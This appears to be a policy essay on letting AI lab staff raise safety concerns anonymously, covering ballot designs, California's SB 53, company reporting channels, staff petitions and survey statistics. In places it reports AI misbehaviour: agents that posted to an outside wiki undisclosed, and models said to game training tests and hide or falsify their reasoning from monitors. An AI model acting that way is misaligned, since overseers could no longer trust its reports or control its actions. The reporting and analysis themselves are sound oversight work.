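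She could also ask an AI model to rewrite it. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite a smaller set of private reviews, telling it to disguise the style and keep the content. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right author for about 41% of the originals and about 15% of the rewritten versions. Rewriting did much less for research papers, where Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 35% to 31%. A paper's subject points to its authors whatever the wording, and so would the subject of a report about a test that only two people ran. Ana would also need to rewrite the report on her own device, because a company chatbot might keep a copy of the original.

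### Publishing the count and sealing the details

The lab could combine a public count with private details that only an independent investigator can read. Callisto's early system did something similar. Data & Society's *Databite No. 56* says that university administrators periodically received aggregate data about assaults that users had recorded but not reported. At the lab, it could work like this:

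1. Everyone answers the release question. Everyone's device also sends an encrypted file of the same size, which is blank unless the person has written something. Sending a file therefore doesn't show that someone has a concern.
2. The trustees publish one company-wide tally. A chain of servers shuffles the files and passes them to the investigator, who alone can open them.
3. The investigator reads every report straight away, even if the tally is 1. A person who would only come forward with others can ask for her report to stay sealed until another one matches it.
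4. The investigator asks follow-up questions through the anonymous mailbox and checks the answers against the lab's records.
5. The investigator tells the board what is wrong with the evidence, in new words, and never hands over the original text.

Under this design, one evaluator with decisive evidence counts for more than one person in 2,000. If she writes that the team ran a dangerous-capability test five times and reported only the best result, the investigator can look for the other four runs. The board can then judge the records without knowing who pointed them out.

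But checking the records could expose her. If the investigator asks for the logs of test 14 on the morning after the ballot, the director will know what the report was about and may guess who wrote it. The investigator should ask for the logs of every test before every release, so that the request reveals nothing about the report. Even then, the finding may point to her. If only two people knew about the four missing runs, the director will suspect both of them as soon as the board asks about the runs.

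The lab would also have to agree in advance that staff may give the investigator confidential information. Otherwise Ana could report anonymously and still be fired for disclosing company secrets if anyone later identified her. The investigator would also hold a highly sensitive file. Using a lawyer, as Callisto does, may protect that file from a court order, but not from a hacker or a careless assistant.

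The investigator also needs an income, and Callisto's history suggests that securing one may be the hardest part. Callisto first tried to sell its system to the university offices that handle complaints. In Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence*, DeTomasi says that these offices lacked the budget and, she thinks, didn't want to find repeat offenders because their universities would lose money and students. Callisto stopped depending on them and, in October 2023, made its system free to anyone with a US university email address. About a year later it ran out of money and announced that it would close, but donors then gave enough to keep it running. An investigator whom the lab pays each year would have a reason to avoid embarrassing it. The lab could reduce that pressure by paying several years' fees in advance into a fund from which it can't withdraw money.

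## What laws and lab policies publish about staff concerns

No leading AI developer publishes how many safety concerns its staff raise. Several run anonymous reporting channels, and California now requires one at the largest developers. These channels send the text of a concern to someone inside the company. The closest thing to publishing only a count is a yearly summary that California's Attorney General must produce from 1 January 2027.

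### California's anonymous channel

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must give its "covered employees" a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by a model that its developer no longer controls. In the example lab, Ana and the other evaluators would almost certainly qualify.

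Ana can use the channel if she believes in good faith that the lab has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for instance by making a false statement about its safety work. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a single incident has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model also has to contribute in one of three ways:

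- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

This is much narrower than asking whether the safety evidence is good enough. Ana could answer "no" to that question because a test was badly designed, without knowing whether the flaw might lead to 50 deaths.

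After a staff member files a report, the lab must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused of wrongdoing.

Under SB 53, the people who run the company learn the substance of the concern, but the public doesn't learn that there was one. Count-only release does nearly the opposite. SB 53's approach is a sensible way to get a flaw fixed, but it exposes Ana to the risks of a written report. The Legislature did not specify whether the lab may paraphrase her words before passing them on, so a dozen executives who know her could read exactly what she wrote.

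### Reports to the state

Ana can also take her concern to the Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53 exempts her report from state public-records requests, but the Attorney General may still send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list doesn't include Ana's confidentiality.

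The yearly summary that the Attorney General sends to the Legislature and the Governor has a better safeguard. It must contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information about the reports the Attorney General has reviewed since the last summary, and it must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality.

The summary will omit concerns that stay inside a company, because the Attorney General never reviews them. If 20 people at the example lab used the internal channel and one went to the state, the summary would count only one.

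### Criticisms of the protections

In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI welcomes the monthly and quarterly updates but finds several gaps in the law. One is that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that her report reveals a violation or a danger.

Suppose an employee misreads a log and sincerely reports that the lab has hidden a dangerous result. She was entitled to use the reporting channel. But if the lab identifies and fires her, and a court decides that the log gave her no reasonable cause for her belief, she has no retaliation claim under this part of SB 53. Anonymity matters most to people in her position, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify them.

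It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide. A lab that lets only covered employees use the reporting channel shrinks the pool of people who could have written a report.

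California's SB 53 does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. Older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, including those SB 53 does not cover. The state's own reporting channels are not required to offer anonymity or confidentiality.

Fines for retaliation are small, at up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat, because SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once she shows that retaliation was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court considering a temporary order to protect her must also consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

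### Whether a small summary can hide anyone

Anonymity in the yearly summary depends partly on how many companies SB 53 covers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. A summary of reports about large developers would therefore have covered only OpenAI.

The list is probably longer now. SpaceX confirmed in February that it was buying xAI, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. SpaceX's revenue should therefore count towards xAI's total and make xAI a large developer. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, and Anthropic should too. Whether these three are covered depends on how much computing power they used to train their models, which outsiders often have to estimate. I would be surprised if all three were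 still below the computing threshold, given how much stronger their models have become this year.

Combining reports from even five companies would do little to hide who raised a concern. If each company has 40 covered employees, and the Attorney General reports two concerns raised by different people across all five, the average chance that a given employee raised one is 2 in 200, or 1%. If the summary adds that both concerns were about a model that escaped from a test environment, and only one company has had such an escape, the chance rises to 2 in 40, or 5%, for employees there. If only four of them investigated the escape, and both concerns came from that group, the chance for each of the four is 50%.

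Readers may be able to fill in such details themselves. From the same date, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its own anonymised summary of critical safety incidents, and readers could match a topic in one summary to an incident in the other.

A company can also compare the Attorney General's summary with its own files. Suppose the example lab received an anonymous internal report in March about a skipped test and did nothing. If the summary later mentions one report about a skipped test, the director can guess that the same person went to the state.

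SB 53 sets no minimum group size, but the Attorney General could adopt one under the duty to protect employees' confidentiality. The office could publish a single yearly total for all companies, with no breakdown by topic, and report any total below 10 as "fewer than 10". Yearly totals of 3, 2, 4 and 3 would each appear as "fewer than 10", and after the fourth year the office could publish the combined total of 12. That would be fairly safe, but legislators would wait four years for one number. The Attorney General would serve them better by investigating the details privately and telling them what was wrong at the company, without linking the finding to a report.

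### OpenAI's channels

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is open to far more people than SB 53's channel. Everyone who works for the company can use it, including interns and contractors. It also covers more subjects, since they can raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

OpenAI staff can report concerns through an anonymous "Integrity Line" run by the Compliance team, and the team can ask follow-up questions without learning who the reporter is. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with a concern, or pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a board committee.

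OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. It reviews safety concerns without a formal investigation, and promises only that Compliance will follow up and tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over. This falls short of the monthly updates SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

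AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy lacks commitments to monthly updates and to quarterly reports to officers and directors. It still rates the policy as the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. OpenAI had fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version, but the new policy doesn't mention regular reports to the board, staff or public on the channel's use.

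A staff-run ballot might break OpenAI's policy, which lists "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels" and unauthorised disclosure to third parties among its examples of misconduct. OpenAI probably had leaks and insecure messaging apps in mind, but staff who set up an outside website to count their colleagues' concerns would want written permission first, particularly after the October dismissals over contact with outsiders.

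According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI also said it would publish a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. The company acknowledged in September that it had not disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. A day earlier, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had published a report on the episode, after finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers.

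Such a framework could give staff a way to make an incident public, but its value would depend on who decides what to publish. If staff flagged 30 episodes and company reviewers accepted four, outsiders would see only four. Publishing both numbers would let outsiders see how many the reviewers had left out.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose to send a report to the executive responsible for the policy or to at least one other executive who doesn't report to that person. If the report is about the responsible executive's conduct, the recipients must include a board member.

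The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, whether or not Anthropic has substantiated them. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it promises to notify the board promptly and "may" notify the public. The public could therefore learn about one serious concern but not the others.

AIWI stresses that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only breaches of this framework. Other misconduct falls under unpublished policies. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but reserves the anonymous channel for breaches of the framework. An evaluator who thought that Anthropic had followed the framework but that it was too weak would have no obvious way to report this anonymously.

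Anthropic also promises to share its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which could help hide who raised a concern. If somebody objects to a passage that the public can't see, at least 200 people could have read it, so the average chance that any one of them is the reporter starts at no more than 0.5%. Anthropic doesn't present this as a privacy measure, and far fewer people may understand the passage, but when a lab shares its evidence widely, later concerns are harder to trace.

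Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct sets out ways for employees and its extended workforce to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and Google gave further details in a survey by the Future of Life Institute. Meta told the institute that it was developing an AI-specific process with an option to report anonymously. All reports would eventually reach the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Staff would need very strong anonymity when a report criticises work that those executives oversee.

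| Scheme | Who may report | Who reads the report | What outsiders learn | Minimum group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, inside the company | Covered employees of large developers | The company, including officers and directors | Nothing | None |
| SB 53, to the Attorney General | Covered employees of all frontier developers | The Attorney General and any agency that receives a copy | A yearly anonymised summary | None |
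| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Everyone who works for OpenAI | Compliance and experts, sometimes leadership or a board committee | Nothing | None |
| Anthropic's framework reports | Staff | A choice of executives, sometimes a board member | Possibly a notice about a serious, substantiated report | None |
| Google's channels | Employees and extended workforce | Not public | Nothing | None published |
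| Meta's planned process | Employees | Internal governance and two senior AI executives | Nothing announced | None announced |

The missing minimums do no harm while companies publish nothing. They would start to matter as soon as a company released figures.

### Laws elsewhere

Other laws are unlikely to produce such figures soon. The Future of Life Institute lists provisions in Illinois's SB 315 that match California's, including an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates.

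The European Commission's AI Office has run an online tool since November 2025 for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. Like a hotline, it gives a regulator the details of a concern but doesn't measure how many colleagues share it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages companies to tell workers about their whistleblowing policy every year, and suggests publishing the policy as one way to make it available.

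The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection against retaliation across the US. Longterm Wiki records that senators introduced it in May 2025 with six co-sponsors from both parties, alongside a companion bill in the House. It had not become law when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in January 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

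### The campaign for published figures

AIWI is trying to get companies to publish voluntarily. Its campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, sets out two steps. At "Level 1", a company publishes its full whistleblowing policy, so that staff and outsiders can judge it. At "Level 2", it publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as:

- how many reports it received and resolved
- what share of them were anonymous
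- how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of reporters later left
- whether staff know about the channel and trust it, perhaps from an anonymous survey.

AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1. Its ratings table shows only OpenAI at that level, while the Safety Index also credits Anthropic with a public policy. The difference may be due to timing or to the narrow scope of Anthropic's document. Neither source found a company at Level 2.

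Large companies in other industries already publish some of this. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. The Safety Index cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems. These firms are much bigger than the example lab, so a company-wide total better protects each reporter's identity.

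A smaller lab would have to be careful about which figures it published. Suppose it announced that two evaluators had reported concerns and that one of them had since left the company. If only one evaluator left that year, anyone who knew the team, including that person's next employer, could work out who had reported. AIWI's campaign page doesn't suggest a minimum group size for these statistics. A lab could publish one total for the whole company and let an outside auditor check the departures and retaliation complaints in private.

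Companies also need to protect people who are only thinking about reporting. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing. An employee who took the training to learn how the anonymous channel worked might therefore come under suspicion before she had reported anything.

### How the Safety Index scores the channels

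The Future of Life Institute scored nine AI companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and the companies' survey answers up to early June 2026. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the other five averaged above 1.0. Google has no public policy, but it scored almost as high as Anthropic because its survey answers counted towards its score.

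All nine scored zero for measuring how well their systems work, for independent certification, and for checking on reporters for at least a year after an investigation. These are the areas that would show whether a channel protects people in practice.

Some individual scores are doubtful. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, even though the Integrity Line offers it under the January policy. The finding that effectiveness figures are missing is harder to dispute, because AIWI looked for them separately and found none.

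The Safety Index also assesses whether companies follow their policies, and its reviewers thought several did not. They were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement that stopped a former director from criticising the company.

One of the institute's examples of good practice is an anonymised survey, much like a staff ballot, in which at least 70% of a company's staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". The Index lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. A lab could publish the result as a single company-wide figure without revealing what anyone had reported. If exactly 70% of the 2,000 staff in the example lab agreed, the other 600 would be a large enough group for each of them to stay anonymous.

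## What a staff count is worth as evidence

A board that receives a tally of 37 can be sure that 37 eligible people answered "no", as long as the credentials and the counting worked. The other 1,963 don't necessarily trust the evidence, because some may have answered "yes" without reading anything and others may not have answered at all. A regulator comparing two labs of the same size, one with 37 concerns and the other with 5, can't tell from the counts whether the second has better evidence or more frightened staff.

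### When most staff don't answer

Suppose only 400 of the 2,000 staff answer, and 240 of them report a concern. That is 60% of those who answered, but nobody knows what the other 1,600 think. If they are all satisfied with the evidence, the true share with a concern is 240 out of 2,000, or 12%. If they all have concerns, it is 1,840 out of 2,000, or 92%.

If a share r of the staff answer honestly and a share p of those report a concern, the share of all staff who have a concern lies between rp and rp + (1 − r). The width of that range, 1 − r, is the share of staff who didn't answer. It is 80 percentage points here, and would be 10 points if 90% of staff took part.

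Large errors are plausible, even though the two extremes are unlikely. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 staff have a concern and 40% of them answer, while only about 11% of the satisfied staff do. That gives 240 concerns among about 400 answers. Now suppose 1,600 have a concern but most are afraid to answer, so only 15% of them do, along with 40% of the satisfied staff. The result is again 240 out of 400. The same published figure fits a lab where 30% of staff are worried and one where 80% are.

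Leaving out the turnout makes a small tally look more reassuring than it is. If 400 of a lab's 2,000 staff answered and 37 reported concerns, the true share of staff with concerns could be anywhere from 1.85% to almost 82%. Announcing the result as "37 of 2,000" would invite readers to count the 1,600 who didn't answer as satisfied.

A lab that expects a poor response could instead pick 400 people at random and work hard to get an answer from each. If all of them replied and 240 had a concern, the margin of error would be about four points either way. But random selection could miss the people who know most. There is a 33% chance that the sample would include none of the five evaluators.

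Good pollsters publish what readers need to judge a count's worth as evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed US adults, chosen at random from its panel, from 4 to 19 February 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 0.9 points. Even that margin covers only chance variation in who was selected, not any difference between people who reply and people who don't.

### Pacing the Frontier

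The largest public count of AI lab staff so far comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a petition published on 28 July 2026 by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. It warned that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged each of them from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

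*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the first day's total. The statement's website later showed 1,171 signers. In September, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) put the number above 1,300. The count grew by about 15% after publication, so the organisers must have gathered most of the signatures beforehand.

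Of the first 1,134 signers of the July statement, 867 (76%) gave their names, compared with only about half in the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter in February. One likely reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the July statement, so signing it was not an act of defiance. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

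Employers' support makes the total harder to interpret. An engineer at Anthropic who signs after the chief executive may share his view or may think signing looks good. Even with that support, 267 people withheld their names, which suggests some were uneasy about being publicly associated with the statement.

Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. Their share of the staff depends on how many people OpenAI employed that summer, which a reader would need to know. If it was 4,000, about 10% signed, and if it was 8,000, about 5% did. Neither figure measures opposition, because a petition doesn't distinguish people who disagreed from people who didn't sign for other reasons, such as being on holiday. The number of signers is a minimum for how many staff agreed, as the 240 concerns were a minimum above, but the petition can't rule out that everyone else agreed too.

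The public also heard a stronger claim than the one the employees had signed. According to Stan, the statement asked only for the option to pause or slow down later, not that anyone do so now. But ABC30's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Under that headline, an employee who wanted the option but opposed using it would have counted as calling for a slowdown.

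### What names add to a number

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for companies to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Many people can privately hold the same opinion without knowing that the others hold it too.

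The difference affects what people do. Suppose 300 of the example lab's staff would refuse to work on a release, but only if at least 200 colleagues would refuse too. If they all keep quiet, none of them learns that enough others would refuse, and the work goes ahead. If the lab publishes a tally of 300, each objector learns that there are 299 others and knows that they have all read the same number.

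A trusted tally can therefore make the number of objectors common knowledge without naming anyone. But it can't show who they are, which matters for several reasons.

Readers can check named signatures. Anyone who doubts that Pachocki signed can ask him, but a count is only as credible as the people and software that produced it. Names also let readers judge the signers' expertise. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. A company-wide tally would not show whether he is right. Signers can also explain themselves. The statement's website has 76 personal comments, including one from a Google engineer who was shocked by the recent pace of progress even after three years of evaluating AI.

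Named people also have bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers who are so hard to replace that executives have to take account of their views. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff say they also helped to move the company towards supporting regulation, though OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. A company can estimate how much it would lose if a particular chief scientist left, but it can't do that for an anonymous tally of 37, because those people might be its best researchers or might have joined last month.

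A list of names leaves out people for whom signing is too risky, such as a junior evaluator on a work visa, who may have seen the test results more recently than the famous researchers who signed.

### What "many employees" leaves out

In November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. That worry is much more specific than the one in the July statement, but Mills doesn't say in her article how many employees held it. The number of her sources can't be used as a count, because some of them worked outside the two companies.

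The article includes its sources' reasons, which a tally would not. Some sources described models that learn to game the tests used in training, and models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources believed the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

So the public knows exactly how many people signed a moderate request, but not how many hold a much more alarming view. The 394 signers at OpenAI did not say that its models were unsafe to release, so their number should not be treated as the number of people who agree with Mills's sources.

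### Surveys that people choose to join

In an October press article, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The figure comes from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency.

The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. Someone who said nothing while a colleague exaggerated a product's accuracy to a client would count towards the 82%, although the headline mentions only safety. The label "AI workers" is also loose and could include both a researcher at Anthropic and a developer who adds chatbots to shopping websites.

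Mousicos gives the percentages without the number of respondents. If 50 people had answered, 82% would be 41 people, and the margin of error would be about 11 points even for a random sample. How the agency found its respondents matters more. If it advertised a survey about keeping quiet at work, it would mostly have attracted people who had done so, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have been just as skewed. Without those details, the survey is reasonable evidence that some people who work on AI keep concerns to themselves, but very poor evidence that four in five do.

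The reasons people gave are more useful. As reasons for staying silent, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. Both penalties depend on identifying the person, so a secret ballot might help with them.

AIWI's own survey of staff at six leading labs covers a better-defined group and has ethics approval from Coventry University. AIWI has promised a report, but the survey's website gives no results yet. Any results will describe only people who chose to take part, and AIWI's checks on whether respondents are genuine can't correct for that. Every question is optional, so each percentage will cover only the people who answered that question. If 300 people took part and only 90 answered a question about retaliation, the result would describe those 90.

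AIWI has reduced one source of bias by telling staff that it won't rank companies, so making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt the company. A lab can't tell staff the same about a release ballot, because the ballot is useful only if its result has consequences.

### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in wording can change a survey's results substantially. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Nolan notes that the figure rose to 10% when the question specified that humanity had lost control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first.

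An open question can produce yet another result. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. According to her title, the survey suggests they are not concerned about an existential threat. But a researcher can think extinction is 5% likely, a very serious risk, and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. The two surveys measured different things, but a newspaper could cite either as what "AI researchers think".

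Readers also look at who wrote the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports suspicions that AI Impacts' funders, some of whom had backed campaigns about existential risk, influenced how it framed its questions. The example lab's management would have a far more direct interest in the answer. It could ask "Do you have any concerns about this model?", get a yes from almost every careful engineer, and then dismiss the high tally as meaningless. Or it could ask "Do you support releasing this model, given our safeguards?" and record fewer objections.

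The second wording also mixes a judgement about the evidence with a judgement about what to do. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Nolan covered, said that staff at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe they must stay ahead of less responsible rivals. Someone with that view could think the safety evidence was poor and still support the release. Asking "Is the safety evidence good enough to release this model?" doesn't fully separate the two judgements. Asking "Does the safety report give an accurate picture of the test results?" would separate them better, but only people who had read both the report and the results could answer it.

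Even with good wording, some staff will answer strategically. An engineer who wants another month to finish her own feature could answer "no" to get a delay. An employee with valuable shares could answer "yes" because a high count of "no" answers might lower their price. Secrecy frees both from pressure, but it also means nobody can ask them to justify their answers.

### Staff surveys in safety documents

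Anthropic has already surveyed its staff and used the counts to help decide how dangerous its models are. The questions were about capability, not whether a release was safe, but the surveys show how a company can use a small count as evidence.

Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, could automate AI research, which would have called for stricter safeguards. Most of the automated tests could no longer rule this out because the model had passed them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

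Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five individually and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report then stated that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this. One of the five had never directly given the lower answer, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the figure. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

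The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 staff had put the chance at 40%, all of them would have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have had a unanimous result in favour of low risk. The survey also opened with a statement that it was a main input to the decision, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1%. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence.

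For the next survey, Anthropic instead reported the answers of 18 staff without following up. The results appear in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's safety tests.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| First answers | 5 did not choose "unlikely" | 1 said it could already replace an entry-level researcher; 4 saw a 50% chance within three months |
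| Follow-up with individuals | Yes | No |
| Result in the main safety document | None thought it met the threshold | The first answers |
| Use | Main evidence on the threshold | Supporting evidence |

The first answers were much closer together than the published results, in which opinion appears to shift sharply, from nobody to several people. Anthropic wrote that it suspected the Mythos numbers would also fall after a "clarifying dialogue". It based its decision mainly on its experience of using the model, and treated the survey as consistent with that experience.

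A secret ballot would have made selective follow-up impossible, since nobody would have known whom to contact. It would also have left real misunderstandings in the result. A lab can prevent most of those by first trying the question on a dozen people and asking what they took it to mean.

### Knowledge and copying

Most people who answer a company-wide ballot will not have studied the evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. That fits Marks's remark about senior staff and suggests that a ballot dominated by uninformed people could understate a problem. But the survey can't show whether familiarity or concern came first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

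Uninformed answers can also hide informed ones. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of answering "no" to any release, however good the evidence. The lab would get an average of about 20 concerns per release. If all five evaluators found a serious flaw, the tally would rise to about 25, but uninformed answers alone would produce a tally of 25 or more about 16% of the time.

The lab could ask a second question, "Have you read the full test results?", and announce in advance that it would publish separate tallies for those who had and those who hadn't. If 60 people had read them and 12 of those objected, along with 25 of the other 1,940, the rates would be 20% and 1.3%. The 20% rate among readers is far more alarming than the overall count of 37 out of 2,000. But publishing it would also raise the average suspicion that any one of the 60 readers had objected to 20%, so the lab would have to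 weigh the extra information against the readers' anonymity.

Answers count for less when people copy each other. Suppose an evaluator answers "no" 70% of the time when the evidence is bad and 30% of the time when it is good. One "no" then multiplies the odds that the evidence is bad by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Five independent ones multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)^5, or about 69. A board that started at even odds should then be nearly 99% sure the evidence is bad. But if four of the five evaluators just copied the first, the same count of five gives the board only one piece of evidence, and it should be 70% sure.

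A secret ballot keeps staff from copying votes already cast, because nobody sees a running total, whereas a petition displays its most famous signers at the top. Staff can still discuss the question with each other. Organizers shouldn't try very hard to prevent this, since an evaluator who explains a flaw to her colleagues is spreading information as well as opinion. The board can learn whether the concerns are independent only from the reasons behind them.

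### Making a count informative

Outsiders could make good use of the example lab's tally if the lab published five things with it or before it:

- **The eligible group:** the number of people entitled to answer, from a list that the lab fixed before the ballot.
- **The question:** the exact wording, the answer options and any introduction that staff saw.
- **The response rate:** how many people answered, with "I don't know enough to say" as a separate figure.
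- **The schedule:** for example, one ballot two weeks before every major release, with a promise to publish every result.
- **The response:** the tally at which the lab must do something, and what it must do.

Ballots held on a fixed schedule are better evidence than a single ballot, because any single tally reflects the habits of that workforce, such as how many people object to everything. If the tallies for four releases are 18, 22, 19 and 61, those habits probably haven't changed much, so the fourth release deserves a closer look. The comparison works only if the question stays the same and turnout is similar. A fixed schedule also stops management from holding ballots only when it expects a good result. If a promised tally doesn't appear, readers can reasonably assume that it was embarrassing.

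Earlier tallies also help set the threshold at which the lab must respond. If each release draws about 20 routine concerns, a threshold of 20 would be reached slightly more than half the time even when nothing is wrong. A threshold of 35 would give a false alarm less than once in 500 releases, but five evaluators with a decisive objection would be too few to trigger a response. Those evaluators need the sealed reports described earlier, which an investigator reads whatever the tally.

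None of the real counts above came with a promised response. A promise would probably raise turnout, since people are more likely to answer if they think it will make a difference, but it would also give them more reason to answer strategically. The lab could limit that by keeping the first response modest. At 35 concerns, for example, an outside reviewer might have ten days to examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. Someone who wanted a delay for her own reasons would gain at most ten days, and staff with real doubts would get an answer based on the evidence.
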